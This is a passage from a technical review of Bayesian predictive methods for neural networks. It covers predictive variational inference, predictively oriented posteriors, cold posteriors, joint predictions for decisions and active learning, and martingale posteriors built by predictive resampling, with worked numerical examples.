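The original architecture also cannot count identical observations. Suppose we toss a coin whose probability of heads has a uniform prior. After two heads in two tosses, the probability of another head is 3/4, and after ten in ten it is 11/12. A transformer without position information combines the observations by taking weighted averages, and the average of ten identical items is the same as the average of two. The transformer therefore gives the same forecast in both cases, however long it trains. TabPFN's second version avoids this by adding a column of random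 noise, which makes the rows distinguishable.

Another test is whether the network's forecast stays the same on average after an outcome drawn from it is added to the data, as it would for every exact Bayesian predictive. Müller and colleagues found in a small experiment that the standard deviation of the network's forecasts tended to shrink over the first few simulated outcomes and then leveled off. They interpret the shrinkage as a violation of this property, though a small one compared with the average standard deviation of 0.21. An error of that size matters little for a single forecast, but it could add up over a long series of simulated outcomes.

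## Choosing the weight distribution by how well it predicts

Most of the methods so far approximate the posterior predictive that a given model and prior imply. Another group instead chooses the weight distribution whose averaged forecast scores best. These methods are motivated by misspecification, where no setting of the weights gives the true distribution. In that case the Bayesian posterior still narrows as data accumulate, usually onto the one setting whose distribution is closest to the truth. Its forecast then becomes a plug-in forecast from that setting, even if a mixture of several settings would predict better.

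### A model with too little noise

In Lai and colleagues' earlier example, the normal-mean model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. The width of the posterior, N(ȳ, 1/n), depends only on n and the assumed noise, so the posterior shrinks to a point as n grows, however scattered the data are. If the true mean is 0, the exact Bayesian predictive approaches N(0, 1). Its 95% intervals contain 67% of outcomes, and its expected log score is 2.92, against 2.11 for the true distribution (lower is better).

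Their method instead keeps a standard deviation of √3 on μ, which gives the forecast the true variance, 3 + 1 = 4.

To see why one method finds this solution and the other does not, compare what they maximize. Ordinary variational inference maximizes

Σ E[log p(y_i|θ)] − KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)),

where the expectation is over q. Predictive variational inference, the method of Lai and colleagues, maximizes

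Σ log E[p(y_i|θ)] − λ r(q),

where r is a regularizer and λ its strength. The first objective contains an average of logs and the second the log of an average. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, and the two are equal only if every θ in q gives the outcome the same density.

In the example, let q be N(0, v). Leaving out a constant, the two terms for an outcome y are

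average of logs: −½(y² + v),

log of the average: −½ log(1 + v) − y²/[2(1 + v)].

Widening q from a point to v = 3 lowers the average of logs by 1.5 for every outcome. It lowers the log of the average by only 0.69 for an outcome at 0, and raises it by 5.3 for an outcome at 4. The log of the average can be high when different values of μ predict different outcomes well, whereas the average of logs requires each μ to predict every outcome well.

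If the outcomes have variance s² around the center of q, the average of logs is highest at v = 0. Only the KL term stops the posterior from collapsing to a single point, and it gives v = 1/n. The log of the average is highest at v = s² − 1, which is 3 here. If s² is below 1, the best v is zero, because averaging can only widen a forecast. A predictive method therefore cannot correct a fixed noise level that is too high.

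### Overfitting and the pull back toward Bayes

The predictive objective fits and scores q on the same data, so it can overfit. Suppose the model is correct, with a true standard deviation of 1, and n = 4. The sample variance around ȳ is below 1 about 74% of the time. In those cases, without a regularizer, v is zero and the forecast is the plug-in predictive.

With more data, the spread of μ can instead be too large. For n = 100, a sample variance one standard error too high is about 1.14, which gives μ a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.10 under the Bayesian posterior. The spread does eventually go to zero, but more slowly than under Bayes' rule, a drawback that Lai and colleagues acknowledge.

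They offer two regularizers. The first is the KL divergence from q to the prior, as in ordinary variational inference, and its influence fades as data accumulate. The second is the KL divergence from q to the exact Bayesian posterior. It leads to pure prediction at λ = 0 and to pure Bayes as λ goes to infinity. One can minimize it without computing p(D), as in ordinary variational inference.

The pull toward the posterior does not weaken as the data grows, because the posterior keeps narrowing. For the example with a true standard deviation of 2 and unlimited data, the best v solves λ(1 + v)² + (1 + v) = 4, which gives the following values.

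| λ | Standard deviation of μ | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 1.00 |

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* argues that such a compromise serves neither prediction nor inference about the parameters. That is true with unlimited data, but the compromise can help when data are scarce. In a simulated regression by Lai and colleagues with 10 observations, the purely predictive fit scored worse than variational inference. As the data grew, the predictive fit overtook variational inference if the model was wrong, and the two converged if the model was right.

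On real data, Lai and colleagues chose the regularizer and λ by cross-validation. Four of their seven models are regressions with normal noise. The table gives log scores per held-out outcome (lower is better), calculated from their totals.

| Outcome | Exact posterior (MCMC) | Variational inference | Predictive variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log earnings | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Children's test scores | 6.80 | 6.79 | 4.25 |
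| Party identification | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Radon levels | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

The gains are small except on the test scores, where the large gain probably has little to do with mixing over parameters. The CRPS for variational inference was about 51 points per child, compared with 10 for the predictive method, so the Bayesian forecasts were far from the actual scores. The model's priors on the intercept and noise level have a standard deviation of 1, which is tiny on the scale of an IQ test. Wider priors would also have fixed most of this.

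The predictive objective also works with other scores. In a simulated regression with heavy-tailed noise, training on a score for 90% intervals gave the right coverage, but training on the log score or the CRPS did not. On the earnings data, however, one fit trained on that interval score had a log score more than three times as bad as variational inference's, and training took 57 minutes instead of 2.

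### Attempts with neural networks

Researchers had optimized the log of the average before, under the name direct loss minimization. *Direct loss minimization algorithms for sparse Gaussian processes* (2020) gives the same reason for it: a Bayesian forecaster averages predictions before the loss is computed, so training should do the same. Wei and Khardon (2022) review the results in *On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Direct loss minimization did significantly better than variational inference in Gaussian processes where both objectives have exact formulas, and better or about equally well where it needed sampling.

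A second line of work comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss on new data with high probability. Masegosa (2020) used a bound that improves on the average of logs by accounting for disagreement among the sampled models. Morningstar and colleagues (2022) put the average of m sampled densities inside the log:

E[log (1/m)(p(y|θ₁) + … + p(y|θ_m))].

When m = 1, this is the ordinary variational term, and as m grows it rises toward the log of the full average. Their bound also contains a term that depends on the unknown data distribution. This term does not involve q, so it can be left out when fitting, but the fitted forecast then has no computable guarantee.

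For neural networks, the results are mixed at best. Morningstar and colleagues did better than variational inference at predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half, under the false assumption that the pixels are independent. Dusenberry and colleagues (2020) found that direct loss minimization did worse than variational inference for networks with a compact form of weight uncertainty.

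In the most direct test, Wei and Khardon trained two image classifiers on four datasets, with an independent Gaussian for each weight and five draws per training step. Direct loss minimization never beat variational inference and was usually worse. Variational inference often reached a better value even of the predictive objective that direct loss minimization optimizes. In one case they report in detail, starting direct loss minimization from the variational solution slightly improved that objective but raised the test loss. They blame both difficult optimization and overfitting.

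This is a serious warning, but it doesn't settle the question for regression. A classifier already outputs a probability for every class, so it may have little to gain from mixing weight settings. A regression network with a fixed Gaussian noise level has more to gain, because mixing can give it wider, skewed or two-peaked forecasts.

In *Bayesian Neural Network Inference via Implicit Models and the Posterior Predictive Distribution*, Dabrowski and Pagendam (2022) let q take almost any shape. They train a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into weights for the first. The generator learns to make the observed outcomes probable under the averaged forecast. They use no explicit prior and warn that training can collapse onto the maximum-likelihood weights, so they always stop it early.

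The collapse follows from Dabrowski and Pagendam's printed loss, which averages the likelihood over draws without taking a log. That average is linear in q, so putting all the probability on the best weight setting always maximizes it. If the log is taken separately for each observation, as in the normal example, a spread-out q can be optimal. With the printed loss, any remaining spread depends on when training stops. Dabrowski and Pagendam show that the generator can produce forecasts with several peaks, but they leave comparisons of coverage to future work.

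### Predictively oriented posteriors

Restricting q to Gaussians, as Wei and Khardon did, limits which mixtures it can form. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* removes the restriction and defines its target as the distribution q, of any shape, that minimizes

(λ_n/n) Σ S(p_q, y_i) + KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)).

Here p_q is the averaged forecast, S is any proper score, and λ_n sets the weight of the data against the prior. With the log score and λ_n = n, the only difference from the exact Bayesian posterior is that the forecasts are averaged inside the log.

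Whether the change helps depends on how the model is wrong. In one of the paper's regressions, the slope is 2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the rest, but the model assumes a single slope. The Bayesian posterior concentrates near a slope of zero. For an input of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, its forecast is centered at 0, where there are hardly any outcomes, and its expected log score is 8.7 (lower is better). An equal mixture of the two slopes, which is the true distribution, scores 1.4.

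In this case, which the paper calls convex recovery, some mixture of settings reproduces the true distribution exactly. In other cases, the best mixture predicts better than any single setting but is still wrong. For some wrong models, such as the normal model with too much noise, no mixture predicts better than the best single setting.

The main theorem takes λ_n proportional to √n, up to logarithmic factors, so 10,000 observations count against the prior roughly as 100 would under Bayes' rule. For large enough n, it gives the following guarantees:

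- If the model is correct, the expected loss exceeds that of the comparable Bayesian method by at most a constant times log(n)/√n.
- If a mixture can beat every single setting, the forecast is strictly better than the Bayesian one and approaches the best mixture.
- Under convex recovery, the forecast approaches the true distribution.

With the log score and convex recovery, the coverage of the prediction intervals also converges to the stated level.

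The paper describes this as predictive dominance over Bayes, which is too strong a claim when the model is correct. With one parameter and n = 10,000, the exact posterior predictive has a loss only about 0.00005 nats higher than predicting with the true parameter, whereas the theorem's log(n)/√n term is 0.09. The theorem allows a much larger loss than Bayes incurs, though the actual loss may be small. It also assumes independent data and gives no minimum value for n. It does not cover approximations that restrict q to a simple family, including the neural-network methods above.

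The largest regression test in the paper predicts the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colors. The model has 21 coefficients and assumes normal noise, but the redshifts are strongly skewed. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow at levels above 90%. The predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a better log score. This is good evidence that mixing can make up for the wrong noise shape, although a noise model with a longer tail might have been a simpler fix.

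In *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026) extend the idea from coefficients to whole functions. When the data follow two separate curves, an ordinary Gaussian process runs between them, while theirs puts probability on both. They prove that it is enough to optimize a distribution over the function's values at the training inputs, and they approximate this with a smaller set of inputs. They report better calibration than standard Gaussian processes on misspecified synthetic data and real regressions.

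### Sampling from m copies of the model

A predictively oriented posterior is hard to compute because the best density at one θ depends on the rest of q. The density has no formula, even up to a constant, so ordinary MCMC does not apply. The first algorithm instead moved many interacting parameter settings in small steps, and its accuracy depended on the step size and the number of settings.

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, found a density that standard samplers can use. They sample m settings jointly, and for the log score the density is proportional to

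{Π_i (1/m)[p(y_i|θ₁) + … + p(y_i|θ_m)]}^α · p(θ₁)···p(θ_m), where α = mλ_n/n.

With m = 1 and λ_n = n, this is the ordinary posterior. As m grows, the distribution of a single setting approaches the predictively oriented posterior, and the KL divergence between the two is at most of order λ_n/m.

A faster sampler works when α is a whole number. It makes α copies of each observation and assigns them at random to the m settings, favoring the settings that explain the observation best. It then updates each setting separately, using only its assigned copies. On a model of crime in 85 French regions in the 1830s, the sampler produced 4,000 draws in about two minutes with m = 256, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about four hours. With m = 16, it took about as long as ordinary Bayesian sampling and already predicted held-out regions significantly better.

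That model has nine parameters, and the other applications, to epidemics and nuclear scattering, are also small. For the regression network with 5,852 weights mentioned earlier, 16 copies would require sampling 93,632 numbers jointly. The theory suggests letting the number of copies, m, grow like √n, so a dataset of 10,000 observations would need about 100 copies. The theory also leaves out inputs, so it does not yet strictly cover regression. Lai and colleagues ran their method with 10,000 parameters, but these were the means of 10,000 unrelated normal variables, which are much easier to estimate than the weights of a network. They leave modern deep models to future work.

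### Cold posteriors

Researchers also debate whether the exact Bayesian posterior predicts best in neural networks. A cold posterior is the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, for a temperature T below 1, and rescaled to integrate to 1. In the normal-mean example it is N(ȳ, Tσ²/n), so T = 0.1 cuts the epistemic variance by a factor of ten. As T approaches zero, only the peaks remain and the posterior becomes a deep ensemble. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that image classifiers predicted much better with cold posteriors than at T = 1.

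Aitchison's result would make this very surprising if the model and prior were right. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) reviews the explanations. One is data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. When Izmailov and colleagues repeated the experiments without it, the effect disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed that the usual implementation counts each image too weakly, which cooling corrects. But Nabarro and colleagues (2022) still found the effect with a more principled treatment of augmentation.

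Another explanation is that benchmark datasets keep mainly images whose labels several people agreed on, as Laurence Aitchison (2021, not the John Aitchison of the 1975 result) pointed out. If each of three people independently chooses a label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, which amounts to a temperature of 1/3. Izmailov and colleagues sampled carefully on such a dataset and found no cold posterior effect, which counts against this as the main cause.

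The prior may also matter. Noci and colleagues (2021) found a stronger cold posterior effect on smaller datasets, where the prior has more influence. Marek and colleagues used a prior that favors confident predictions and nearly matched a cold posterior while keeping T = 1. This suggests that the ordinary model overestimates label noise, and that one can correct this without abandoning Bayes' rule.

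The approximation itself can produce the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared several approximations on three image datasets without data augmentation, using four priors and temperatures down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior hardly mattered. Cooling helped mean-field variational inference a lot and the Laplace approximation to a varying degree, but had little effect on sets of networks that repel one another in weight space.

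A possible reason is that mean-field inference can make the weights too certain and the predictions too uncertain at the same time. According to Cheng and colleagues, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows this.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two weights with standard normal priors, and the data determine the sum with a precision (one over the variance) of 99. Each weight remains uncertain, with a variance of 0.50, but their errors mostly cancel, so the sum has a variance of only 0.010. Mean-field inference cannot represent this cancellation. It gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and the sum a variance of 0.02, twice the correct value. A temperature of ½ halves these variances, which corrects the variance of the sum but moves those of the weights further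 from 0.50.

Cheng and colleagues tested only approximate methods and tuned them for accuracy rather than for a probability score. Their results are therefore evidence about common approximations at T = 1, not about the exact predictive. The best evidence on the exact predictive still comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who used long sampling runs and found no need for cooling without data augmentation. Their finding weakens the cold posterior effect as an argument against exact Bayes, though it doesn't prove that exact Bayes predicts best.

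In regression, adjusting the assumed noise variance is usually a simpler remedy. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance σ² to the power 1/T has the same effect on the weight posterior as assuming a noise variance of Tσ². Marek and colleagues note that regression users commonly tune the noise level anyway. Cooling helps when a model assumes too much noise, while a wider posterior scores better when the model assumes too little, as in the slope experiment of Deshpande and colleagues.

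### What the spread means

When a regression network learns its own noise level, more than one solution may predict best. In the normal example, if the model also learns its noise variance, any combination in which the variance of μ and the noise variance add up to 4 gives the same forecast. An epistemic variance of 3 with a noise variance of 1 fits the data as well as an epistemic variance of 0 with a noise variance of 4, so the choice between them depends on the regularizer. Lai and colleagues are not worried by this, because regularization settles the choice in practice and, in their view, the extra freedom lets the method adjust for a wrong model and predict better. But someone who wants to know how much more data would help cannot rely on the split between epistemic and noise variance.

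Even when the predictive solution is unique, it does not describe uncertainty about a true value. For example, after 10,000 observations with a standard deviation of 2, the sample mean is typically within about 0.02 of the true mean. The predictive solution with fixed noise still gives μ a standard deviation of 1.73. The Bayesian posterior gives 0.01, which is half as wide as it should be but much closer.

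Lai and colleagues instead interpret the spread as variation in the population. In their interpretation, each observation has its own parameter, and q estimates how these parameters are distributed. They simulated such a case by generating noisy microscope images of a protein whose two chains open to different degrees in different molecules. The Bayesian posterior collapsed to a single degree of opening, while the predictive method recovered the two-peaked distribution.

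The interpretation can also mislead. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* fits a logistic curve relating distance to the probability of success for 5,988 golf putts. The resulting posterior has two peaks, which the paper suggests may reflect two groups of golfers. But a putt either goes in or misses, so the score at each distance depends only on the average probability of success. The data cannot show whether that average comes from two groups or from one curve that is not logistic. When Lai and colleagues fitted the same kind of data with a curve based on the geometry of a putt, the curve fitted well and the predictive posterior concentrated on a single setting, with no need for a second group.

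## Joint predictions and parameter uncertainty from simulated data

Many decisions depend on the joint distribution of several outcomes, or on epistemic variance separated from noise. A single-input predictive provides neither, because it describes only one outcome at one input. Sampled weights provide both, but methods that skip the weight posterior have to get this information another way, for example by simulating future data.

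### The average of 100 outcomes

Suppose a network makes forecasts at 100 inputs, each with an epistemic variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Every single-input predictive then has a variance of 2. If the epistemic errors at any two inputs have correlation ρ and the noise is independent, the average of the 100 outcomes has variance

(1 + 99ρ)/100 + 1/100.

The variance is 1.01 if all the inputs share the same epistemic error (ρ = 1) and 0.02 if their errors are independent (ρ = 0). A 95% interval for the average extends 1.97 either side of the forecast with shared errors and 0.28 with independent ones. If the errors are shared but the interval is calculated as if they were independent, it contains the average only 22% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.12, six times the value for independent errors.

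But shared errors make comparisons easier. The difference between two outcomes has a variance of 2 if they share the same epistemic error, which cancels, and 4 if their epistemic errors are independent.

The 100 single-input predictives are identical in both situations, so coverage, CRPS and log scores for individual outcomes cannot distinguish them. The difference appears in the log score for all the outcomes together, which worsens by 32 nats if the errors are shared but the outcomes are forecast as independent.

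### Decisions that need more than single-input predictives

An insurer that sets aside money for 100 claims needs a forecast of their total. With the variances above, the total has a standard deviation of about 100 if the errors are shared and 14 if they are independent. The same applies to an investor with a portfolio of 100 assets.

Correlations also determine how much one can learn from a new outcome. Suppose one outcome is 2 higher than its forecast. If the errors are shared, the other 99 forecasts should rise by 1 and their epistemic variance should fall to 0.5, but if the errors are independent, neither should change.

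Someone who keeps all the data can refit the model to find this out, but a system that processes a stream of data often stores only a summary. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves that for such a system to forecast each next outcome almost as well as exact Bayesian inference, its summary must keep almost all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. This holds even if we score the system on one outcome at a time.

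Bayesian optimization searches for the input with the highest function value, using as few evaluations as possible. This search depends on the epistemic variance rather than the noise. Suppose two inputs both have a predictive distribution of N(0, 2), but the epistemic variance is 1.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The chance that the function is above 2 is about 7% at the first input and practically zero at the second. Thompson sampling, a popular search rule, draws one random function from the posterior and tries the input where that function is highest, so it needs joint draws over all the candidate inputs.

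In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues give an example with two coins. One is fair, and the other is a trick coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but two tosses of the trick coin always agree. A player who wants as many heads as possible in 100 tosses should toss the trick coin first, then keep tossing it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This gives about 75 heads on average. A player who knows only the single-toss probabilities has no reason to prefer either coin and can expect 50.

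Joint predictions can matter even when the decision-maker learns nothing between decisions. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user of unknown type. Two of the available films each appeal strongly to one type of user but not the other, so each has a 50% chance of success. Two others have a 62% chance each. Recommending the two films with the better individual chances leaves a 13% risk that the user likes neither, while recommending the two specialized films almost guarantees that the user likes one.

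Wen and colleagues also bound the expected reward lost by acting on an inaccurate joint predictive. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the expected KL divergence from the exact joint predictive is d, the loss is at most √(2d). The guarantee is weak, since a divergence of 0.02 nats already allows a loss of 0.2, but it covers every decision whose reward depends only on the jointly predicted outcomes. Under some regularity conditions, d approaches the divergence between the exact and approximate posterior distributions over functions as the number of outcomes grows. Joint predictives therefore lie between the single-input predictive and the distribution over functions described earlier.

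### Choosing the next measurement

Active learning means choosing which outcome to measure next. A common rule picks the measurement expected to give the most information about the weights. If the forecast is Gaussian with epistemic variance v and noise variance σ², the expected information is ½ log(1 + v/σ²). With constant noise, the rule picks the input with the largest epistemic variance. This input is often at the edge of the input space, where forecasts are rarely needed.

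Suppose we want a good forecast at a target input where the epistemic variance is 1. The noise variance is 1 everywhere, and we can measure an outcome at either of two inputs.

| | Distant input | Nearby input |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance | 4 | 1 |
| Correlation with the error at the target | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Information about the weights | 0.80 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Information about the target outcome | 0.002 nats | 0.11 nats |
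| Epistemic variance at the target afterwards | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The weight-based rule would choose the distant input, which would hardly improve the forecast we want.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) instead propose choosing the candidate that gives the most information about the target outcome, averaged over the inputs where forecasts will be needed. They found that this gave better predictions than the weight-based rule across a range of datasets and models. But the new rule requires the joint predictive for the candidate and the target, not just their single-input predictives.

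### How well do the usual methods predict jointly?

Osband and colleagues tested this on simulated classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. The table gives the KL divergence of the forecasts from the true probabilities, for one outcome and for ten outcomes together. Lower values are better.

| Method | One outcome | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
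| Mean-field variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A prior function is a fixed random network added to each ensemble member, which makes the members disagree more where data is scarce. Adding prior functions made no difference to forecasts of single outcomes but greatly improved joint forecasts.

Osband and colleagues then used the methods to make decisions. At each of 50,000 steps, a program used Thompson sampling to pick one of 1,000 actions and saw only the outcome of that action. The total reward lost correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the single-outcome score. The correlation is based on a small sample, because the experiment included few kinds of methods and left out MCMC, which needed too much computation. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural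 Networks* (2023) later found the same pattern on the same testbed. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding a small network with a random input to an ordinary one gives better joint predictions than the other methods with less computation.

For regression, the best evidence comes from Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020). *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* compares the correlations predicted by seven methods on eight real datasets and ranks the methods from 0 (best) to 6. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average rank of 1.8, deep ensembles 1.9, Gaussian processes 2.0, function-space variational inference 2.3 and mean-field variational inference 4.4. Dropout, which randomly switches off units when making predictions, came last with 4.7, even though it did well on single-outcome log scores.

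On synthetic data, methods that estimated correlations more accurately also tended to choose more useful measurements for predicting at known test inputs (r = 0.76). By contrast, more accurate variances did not improve the choices of a rule that used only variances.

Deep ensembles did well in this comparison but badly in the classification testbed. This may be because Wang, Sun and Grosse replaced every method's means and variances with those of a reference model to isolate the correlations. The replacement could hide cases where the ensemble members' predictions differ too little when data is scarce, which is the problem that prior functions address.

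They made this replacement because they found that the joint log score of a random batch of inputs depends almost entirely on the single-input forecasts. Wen and colleagues object that the joint log score guarantees good decisions, while the single-outcome score does not. Both points are right, because the joint score is the right measure but random inputs are usually too far apart for their outcomes to be related.

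*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compared the optimal forecaster in a logistic regression with one that treats every outcome as an independent coin toss. With five or more input dimensions, their scores differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 random inputs. Drawing ten test points from only two random inputs was enough to separate the forecasters, because outcomes at the same input share an epistemic error. If the epistemic and noise variances are both 1, ignoring that shared error for ten outcomes at one input increases the expected log loss by 2.3 nats.

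### Building a joint forecast one outcome at a time

Methods based on weights or functions give joint predictions directly. For example, *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the linearized Laplace approximation is a Gaussian process. The covariance of its errors at x and x′ is J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ.

A method that outputs only single-input predictives can still produce a joint one if it accepts new data:

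p(y₁,y₂|x₁,x₂,D) = p(y₁|x₁,D) · p(y₂|x₂, D with (x₁,y₁) added).

SSLA and prior-data fitted networks can evaluate both factors. A distilled student cannot, because its weights belong to one dataset.

*When, Where, How* (2026) uses this formula to choose measurements with a pretrained network for tabular data. It adds the candidate input to the dataset with each possible label and records how the forecast at the target changes. Averaging these changes, weighted by the probability of each label, gives the information that the candidate would provide about the target. This requires one extra dataset per label. Regression would require a sample or grid of outcomes instead.

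Exact Bayesian predictives give the same joint forecast whichever outcome comes first, but a trained network might not. A network can avoid the choice of order by processing all the new inputs together. However, *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network of this kind whose joint forecast for some inputs changes when the user asks about an additional input. This does not matter if the user always asks about the same set of inputs, such as all the pixels of an image.

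### De Finetti's and Doob's theorems

We can also recover the uncertainty about parameters if we keep adding simulated outcomes. Suppose a forecaster has seen h heads in n tosses of a coin and predicts heads on the next toss with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). This rule involves no parameter or prior. Under this rule, a head followed by a tail has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a tail followed by a head. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of the outcomes.

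Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that exchangeable forecasts for an infinite sequence always imply a prior over a parameter. The forecaster behaves as if the parameter were drawn from that prior and the outcomes were then drawn independently given the parameter. For the rule above, the parameter is the coin's probability of heads and the prior is uniform.

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem gives a way to get the parameter from the forecasts. Suppose we have seen two heads in two tosses. We simulate a third toss with a 3/4 chance of heads, add the result to the data, update the chance of heads, simulate a fourth toss, and continue forever. The share of heads converges to a value that differs each time we repeat the simulation. These values follow the posterior that Bayes' rule gives under a uniform prior. This posterior has density 3p², where p is the probability of heads.

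Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker argue in *Martingale posterior distributions* that uncertainty about a parameter comes from the observations we have not seen. If we had the whole population, we could calculate the parameter, so they start by forecasting the missing observations instead of choosing a prior.

The forecasts must make the distribution of the simulated data converge. The martingale condition is sufficient for this. It requires each forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. After two heads, the coin rule gives heads a probability of 0.75. Another head would raise this to 0.8 and a tail would lower it to 0.6, and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The condition is weaker than exchangeability, so it allows forecasting rules that no prior could produce.

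### Predictive resampling

The method works as follows:

1. Forecast the next observation from the data.
2. Draw an outcome from that forecast and add it to the data.
3. Update the forecast and repeat until the dataset is very large.
4. Compute the quantity of interest, such as a mean or a regression coefficient, from the real and simulated data together.
5. Start again from the real data and repeat the whole process many times.

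The distribution of the results is the martingale posterior. The repetitions are independent, so they can run in parallel, and no Markov chain has to converge.

In the normal-mean example, the predictive after m observations is N(ȳ_m, σ²(1 + 1/m)), where ȳ_m is their average. A new outcome y moves the average by (y − ȳ_m)/(m + 1). This step has mean zero and variance

σ²(1 + 1/m)/(m + 1)² = σ²(1/m − 1/(m + 1)).

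The steps are independent and normal, so their variances add. From n real observations up to a total of N, the sum telescopes to σ²(1/n − 1/N). As N grows, the distribution of the final average approaches a normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n, which is the usual posterior. With n = 4 and σ = 1, stopping at N = 100 gives a variance of 0.24 instead of 0.25.

If we simulate from the plug-in predictive, N(ȳ_m, σ²), and still update the average after every outcome, the final variance for n = 4 is 0.22, not far below the correct 0.25. But if we draw all the simulated outcomes from the original plug-in forecast without updating it, their average always converges to ȳ and the variance is zero. The uncertainty about the mean therefore comes almost entirely from updating the forecast on new data, and the width of the first forecast matters much less.

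### Simulated data for neural networks

In *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) take one gradient step after each simulated outcome, because refitting the network each time would take far too long. Starting from a trained network, they repeatedly pick a random training input, draw an outcome from the network's own forecast, and move the weights to make that outcome more probable. The gradient averages zero because the outcome comes from the network's forecast, so the weights satisfy a martingale condition. Step k is proportional in size to 1/(n + k), and the final weights count as one posterior sample.

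Because the appropriate step size differs between weights, they rescale the gradient by an estimate of the inverse Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how strongly the forecasts depend on each weight. For the normal mean, this rescaling reproduces the plug-in simulation above, with its variance of 0.22.

The method explores only the area around one fitted network. It also differs greatly from Bayesian inference in how it treats weights that the data do not affect. For example, the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image has a gradient of zero and never moves. Keeping such weights fixed would avoid the way they disturb predictions on noisy images under the Bayesian posterior, but it also removes uncertainty that may be justified. Zhumekenov and colleagues tested only classification. Their small example started from the average of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples,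 so it does not show how the method performs without first running a sampler.

In *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2023) train a network to generate the simulated data. A neural process, like a prior-data fitted network, learns from many datasets how to turn a new one into predictions. Earlier versions often represented uncertainty about the function with a Gaussian random vector. Lee and colleagues instead generate extra observations from random noise and feed them to the network along with the real ones. Each set of generated observations leads to a different function.

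During training, Lee and colleagues average the probability of all the outcomes in a task over several generated sets and then take the log. This scores the outcomes jointly, which rewards the generator for functions whose errors are similar at related inputs. At first the network could ignore the generated observations, so they added a training term that rewards good predictions from those observations alone. Generating internal representations of the observations worked much better than generating the observations themselves. They report better predictions than earlier neural processes on synthetic and real regression tasks. However, the generator learns whatever distribution predicts well, so its spread need not match the posterior under any prior a modeller would choose.

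Deep ensembles can also be interpreted in terms of future data. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (Wu and Williamson, 2024) compares them with the Bayesian bootstrap, which assumes that all future observations will repeat existing ones and fits the model to randomly weighted observations. Wu and Williamson prove that, under certain conditions, the observation weights have no effect if a classifier can fit every training label perfectly, which makes the bootstrap equivalent to an ensemble. They therefore consider ensembles misspecified, because real test images are new. They instead simulate future images by blending pairs of training images and their labels, which improved predictions and calibration on image classification.

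The equivalence does not extend to noisy regression in general. In the normal-mean example, an ensemble has no spread, while the Bayesian bootstrap gives an average that varies roughly as much as the posterior.

### Resampling from a prior-data fitted network

A prior-data fitted network outputs the total predictive variance, which doesn't show how uncertain the mean is. Predictive resampling could separate the two parts, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) describes two obstacles. First, earlier work found that transformers often violate the martingale condition. Second, rerunning the network as the dataset lengthens takes time at least cubic in the number of simulated outcomes.

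They therefore run the network once for each input x. They draw an outcome from the network's forecast, shift a fraction α of the forecast's probability toward that outcome, and repeat from the updated forecast with a smaller α. Because each outcome is drawn from the current forecast, the shifts average to zero and the martingale condition holds. By default, they simulate 50 runs of 50 outcomes each, which takes seconds.

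Stopping early can make the intervals too narrow; with 200 observations, ten input variables and 1,000 simulated outcomes, the error would be almost 40%. Nagler and Rügamer enlarge α to compensate, and report well-calibrated intervals in simulated and real examples.

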